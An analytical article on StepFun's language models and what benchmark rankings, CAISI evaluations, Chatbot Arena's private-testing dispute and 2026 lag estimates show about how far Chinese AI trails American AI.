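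In September, StepFun said the Preview was on the "Pareto frontier" of intelligence and cost, meaning that no other model was both better and cheaper. The Preview cost $0.71 per index task, about an eighth as much as Claude Opus 5.

The Preview lost this advantage in the next version, which had longer tests. By November, Artificial Analysis put its cost at $2.35 per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had scored much higher in October, with 55, and cost $1.27 per task. StepFun says Step 5 costs 36% less per task than the Preview, or about $1.50. That is still more than GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 15 points higher than Step 5.

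According to a DoNews column by 市象 (2026), *阶跃杀回第一梯队，Agent开始算总账*, StepFun's speech model StepAudio 3 Realtime came first in the world in two Artificial Analysis tests, scoring 98.9% for handling the flow of conversation and 99.7% for reasoning about spoken questions. Both are outright first places, though they are little evidence of how well StepFun's language models perform.

### StepFun's own benchmarks

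StepFun also publishes its own comparisons, which tend to put its models closer to the American leaders. It reported that Step 3.5 Flash averaged 81.0 across eight benchmarks, above Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro (80.7) and Claude Opus 4.5 (80.6) but below GPT-5.2 (82.2).

The models' order depends on which tests are included. Three of the eight are mathematics contests, on which all these models scored above 78%. Another, BrowseComp, measures how well a model finds information on the web. Step 3.5 Flash beat Claude by 11.2 points and Gemini by 9.8 on that test. Without BrowseComp, the averages are 83.8 for Claude, 83.7 for Gemini and 82.7 for Step 3.5 Flash. Claude also led by 6.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real programming problems.

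Artificial Analysis had removed two of the eight tests, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, from its index in January 2026, a month before the model's release. The model later scored 17 on version 4.3 of the index. This score cannot refute StepFun's average of 81, because the tests and dates differ, but it does show that the average is a poor guide to performance on harder work.

The comparisons for Step 3.7 Flash were less even. StepFun stated in its notes that it had evaluated the model itself on GDPval, a test of office work, but had taken rivals' scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. It also compared the model's result on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with results that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported for version 2.0. StepFun disclosed both mismatches, but the chart alone does not show them.

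StepFun relied more on its own tests for Step 5 Preview. They include StepCodeBench, which draws on 553 software projects, and three tests of financial research. In StepFun's own published results, the Preview also ranked second on three outside benchmarks, behind either GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. One of these benchmarks, FrontierFinance, has 220 expert-written questions and 11,543 marking criteria.

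The announcement also described two day-long experiments. In one, the Preview spent about 22 hours speeding up a program for an Nvidia chip. The program reached 508 trillion operations per second, 3% more than Claude Opus 5 achieved. In the other, the Preview had to improve a small Qwen model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with 30 problems. The score rose from 53.3% to 60%, a gain of two correct answers, and equaled Claude's result. Both experiments demonstrate sustained work, but single runs are weak evidence for ranking two models.

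Step 3.5 Flash came fourth of five models, behind GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, in StepFun's own test of whether a model asks for missing information when a request is ambiguous.

### The return to the first tier

Chinese commentators saw the September score as a comeback. 爱范儿 said in *体验完 Step 5 Preview，我发现阶跃重新坐上国产大模型主桌* (2026) that StepFun was back at the "main table" of Chinese AI. The reviewer had used Step 5 Preview to build a board game, a speedboat game set in Venice and a scene with dozens of hot-air balloons.

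The column 市象 went further, writing that StepFun had fought its way back into the first tier and citing the score of 44 and second place among open models. In the column's own trial, which was more demanding than a game, the Preview collected the half-year reports of 19 Chinese liquor companies, flagged inconsistent figures and produced nine files in seven minutes. The column did not give the same job to another model, so the trial shows that the Preview was useful but not which tier it belonged to.

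市象 also observed that September's releases had left the top scores close together, which weakens the column's argument based on second place. Five weeks later, version 5 spread the scores out and left the Preview 17 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Step 5 cut that gap to six points, so its result supports the first-tier claim better than the score that prompted the claim.

Some of the coverage was not independent. The reports on Step 5 by 爱范儿 and 第一财经 open with nearly the same two paragraphs, including the claim about models below a trillion parameters, and 市象 repeats a passage on benchmark results from StepFun's September announcement. A claim that appears in several outlets may therefore come only from StepFun.

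The foreign reports were fewer and more reserved. EconoTimes attributed the efficiency figures to StepFun and presented the release as one of several Chinese models for complex software and research work. Faisal described the performance as near the frontier but warned that StepFun had compared Step 5's costs only with its own preview's. He advised buyers to test the model on their own work. Neither article mentioned a return to the first tier or a first place in the world.

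## What the rankings show about the gap between US and Chinese AI

Step-2's high rank seemed to fit what Chinese founders were saying at the time. In the Caixin Weekly article *Chinese AI Startups Make Gains in Challenge to U.S.-based OpenAI*, Liu (2025) reported that the founders of all six tigers thought Chinese models had nearly caught up with OpenAI's on some metrics. But the companies had less money and computing power than OpenAI and faced US restrictions on advanced chips.

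The argument from a Chinese model's high rank to a small gap between the countries depends on three assumptions:

- The test measures general ability.
- The models on the board are the best each country has.
- Every model earned its score under the same conditions.

Even if all three hold, a rank doesn't show how far apart two models are. A more useful measure is the capability lag, the time between when a model from one country first reaches a given score and when a model from the other first matches it.

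### Turning Step-2's rank into time

This lag can be estimated for November 2024 from the table published by White and colleagues. For each of Step-2's scores, the lag is the number of days from the date of the earliest American model that did at least as well to 19 November, the date of Step-2's reported ranking. The American dates come from the models' names.

| Score | Step-2 | Earliest US model at that level | Its score | Lag |
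|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global average | 55.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June 2024 | 58.2 | 152 days |
| Data analysis | 54.9 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June 2024 | 56.7 | 152 days |
| Mathematics | 48.9 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June 2024 | 53.3 | 152 days |
| Reasoning | 55.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June 2024 | 57.2 | 152 days |
| Coding | 46.9 | GPT-4 Turbo, 9 April 2024 | 49.0 | 224 days |
| Language | 44.5 | Claude 3 Opus, 29 February 2024 | 50.4 | 264 days |
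| Instruction following | 79.9 | gemini-exp-1121, 21 November 2024 | 80.1 | −2 days |

Overall, Step-2 was five months behind. By category, the answer runs from a two-day lead to a lag of almost nine months.

Some of these figures depend on small score differences. In data analysis, Claude 3 Opus scored 54.3, which was 0.6 points below Step-2. If it had scored slightly higher, the lag in that category would have been 264 days instead of 152.

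The overall lag of 152 days is steadier, though chance could move Step-2's average by about three points. If the average were three points higher, the first American model to match it would still be the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the lag would stay the same. If it were three points lower, the first would be the GPT-4o of 13 May, and the lag would be 190 days. Leaving out instruction following also keeps the lag at 152 days.

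The choice of dates matters more. StepFun launched Step-2 in July 2024, and if that version was already as good as the one LiveBench tested, the lag was only a few weeks. But the maintainers removed older models from the board, so an American model missing from the table may have reached Step-2's level before June.

A combined score, which the research firm SemiAnalysis scaled so that the best model in each period scores 100, gave a similar result. DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, nearly matching the 95.5 of GPT-4o, which was by then seven months old.

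### Whether the tests measure general ability

There is good evidence that models have something like general ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, relies on it to compare models across tests. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

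CAISI chose this formula partly because it predicts results well. A single number per model can do that only if models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others.

But the size of the gap still depends heavily on the tests. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, DeepSeek's own results put its model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, while CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The results below show where the difference came from.

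| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Programming | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Programming, non-public | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning, non-public | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |

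All three models score near the ceiling on mathematics, so those results can't show much of a gap. The two programming tests are more revealing. DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.5 by seven points on the public test and by 34 on PortBench, CAISI's own private test. Contamination of the public test could explain why the gaps differ, but so could the tasks, since PortBench requires a model to rewrite a whole program in another language.

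CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it can't have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly, but the overall result still depends on how the tests are weighted. Each of five subjects counts for a fifth of the total, and hacking and abstract reasoning have one test each, so DeepSeek's two lowest scores outside programming make up 40% of the total. An evaluator that gave hacking less weight would probably have found a shorter lag.

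*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found different lags on public and private tests. Models with open weights were four to six months behind the best closed ones on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Most of LiveBench's questions were public when Step-2 was tested, so the five-month lag measured there may be an underestimate.

CAISI's earlier evaluations also found Chinese models behind. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model was the most capable from China when Moonshot released it in November 2025, but trailed the leading American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that DeepSeek's earlier models performed worse than American models and cost more. By 2026, however, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of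 similar ability, on five of seven tests.

### Models missing from the board

Companies competing for customers have a strong reason to release their best models. Only released models matter to a buyer, but unreleased ones also matter for judging what a country can do.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could build complete, working cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to selected organisations that defend software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had also named GLM-5.3 the most capable open model in cybersecurity. Comparing Chinese models only with publicly available American ones leaves out Mythos Preview and could make the lag look shorter than five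 months.

Chinese companies can hold models back too. If American developers finish a model *a* months before releasing it, and Chinese developers finish theirs *c* months before, then

true lag = public lag + a − c

Secrecy therefore hides part of the American lead only if American companies wait longer than Chinese companies to release their models. They have had reason to do so in cybersecurity, but nobody outside the companies knows the usual values of *a* and *c*.

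The developers missing from LiveBench's table when Step-2 was listed were mostly Chinese. If one of these Chinese developers had a better model than Step-2 in November 2024, or had reached Step-2's level earlier, China was less far behind the US than Step-2 was.

### Unequal conditions on Chatbot Arena

LiveBench treats every model alike, although White and colleagues acknowledge that some kinds of prompt suit certain model families better. Chatbot Arena has faced a more serious complaint from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper that examined two million votes and 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the Arena.

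"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper about Chatbot Arena, found that some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model on the site and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten in early 2025. This can raise a score even when the versions are equally good, because each rating is partly luck and the developer publishes only the highest.

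To check this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052. A 17-point lead means winning only about 52% of votes, but four other models ranked between the two copies. Two different versions of a larger model finished 38 points and nine places apart.

The size of the advantage is disputed. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one passage, and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the gain is only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it fades as new votes come in. Arena also noted, correctly, that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise, but a developer that can choose the higher score still benefits.

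The organisers objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the versions are assumed to vary. A short calculation supports this. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of 65. The confidence intervals for the two identical copies imply a standard deviation of about 11 from chance in the voting alone, which would give a gain of 17 points.

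Much of the disagreement comes from what each side simulated. The organisers used identical versions, so any gain was luck, while the researchers let the versions differ in quality, so the developer would release a model that voters do prefer. According to The Decoder, the organisers consider releasing the preferred model a good thing.

It is less clearly good if the model improves only at pleasing Arena voters. The researchers trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a version of Llama rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the Arena. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena replied that a language model, not human voters, had judged the ArenaHard answers. The experiment shows that a model can be tuned to the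 Arena, but not how much any company gained from doing so.

Developers also had unequal access to the data. Google and OpenAI together received about 40% of it, according to the paper. Arena accused the researchers of putting the share of open models at 8.8% when it was 40.9%. But the paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight models, a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. Arena says that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, that any developer may test privately, and that it published its testing policy in March 2024. It also promised to mark some scores as provisional until it has enough new votes.

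These problems probably made the American lead look larger. Meta, Google and Amazon, the heaviest users of private testing in the study, are all American. Many leading Chinese models have open weights, and such models received fewer votes and the site retired them more often. However, a Chinese company that tested many versions would gain just as much.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI revived the argument that leaderboard rankings show the gap between US and Chinese AI when it announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, or building the part of a website that visitors see. It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the general text ranking, and cost 40% less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported these results the next day.

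In a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that even Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive who warned that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism", acknowledged that K3 seemed very good.

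In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's published results for K3. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Fable 5 on only 12. Developers usually choose benchmarks that suit their models, so losing most of them to Fable 5 is fairly strong evidence that K3 had not caught up with it.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) gives a reason to discount the Arena results in particular: users' votes seem to measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users, rather than how well a model performs in long, consequential work. This probably applies less to web pages, which voters can try out, than to long written answers.

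Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted K3 with an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ten weeks earlier that China was six to twelve months behind. But Amodei was talking about the most dangerous cyber capabilities, which building web pages does not test.

A week after K3's announcement, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which includes a benchmark for turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. K3 could thus lead the world in one skill and be far behind in another.

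### Estimates of the lag in 2026

Most recent estimates compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons are similar because the best open model is Chinese. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) averaged the lags on 18 benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of cybersecurity tests from Epoch AI. The table lists their results with three others.

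| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | Best open model, general index | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Open models, general index, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open models, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Dborin | June 2026 | Open models, average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months |
| UK institute, in The Decoder | Before July 2026 | Open models | 4–7 months |
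| Barry | October 2026 | Best open model, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| NIST | May 2026 | Chinese models, five subjects | 8 months |

Raschka's figure is the lowest partly because of its timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, so by 3 December it had reached 93 days. Epoch AI's figure averages over most of a year, so it includes the long waits between releases as well as the days just after them.

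The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's measure. The lag of a country's open-weight models is therefore a poor guide to its AI ability when it keeps its best models closed, as the United States does.

Whether China is catching up also depends on the measure. In Raschka's data, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Dborin saw a similar decline on the Intelligence Index and extended the trend, which put the lag at zero on 3 December 2026, the day Raschka published his figure of 93 days. Dborin himself doubted the forecast because the average lag across the 18 benchmarks had barely changed.

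Lags in months also depend on how fast the leaders are moving. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, found that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, and that this length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models. The lag is then

5.5 × log₂(1.74) = 4.4 months

If closed models doubled every 3.9 months, Mozilla's figure for open models, the same ratio would amount to a lag of only 3.1 months. A country can therefore be fewer months behind without having narrowed the gap in ability. Comparing Step-2's five-month lag in 2024 with Raschka's three-month lag in 2026 is risky for this reason, and also because the two figures come from different tests.

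Because Step 5 trails Kimi K3.1 Pro, the national estimates are too favourable for StepFun.

These estimates don't cover the resources for building the next models. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That difference affects how many large models each country's companies can train and how many customers they can serve.
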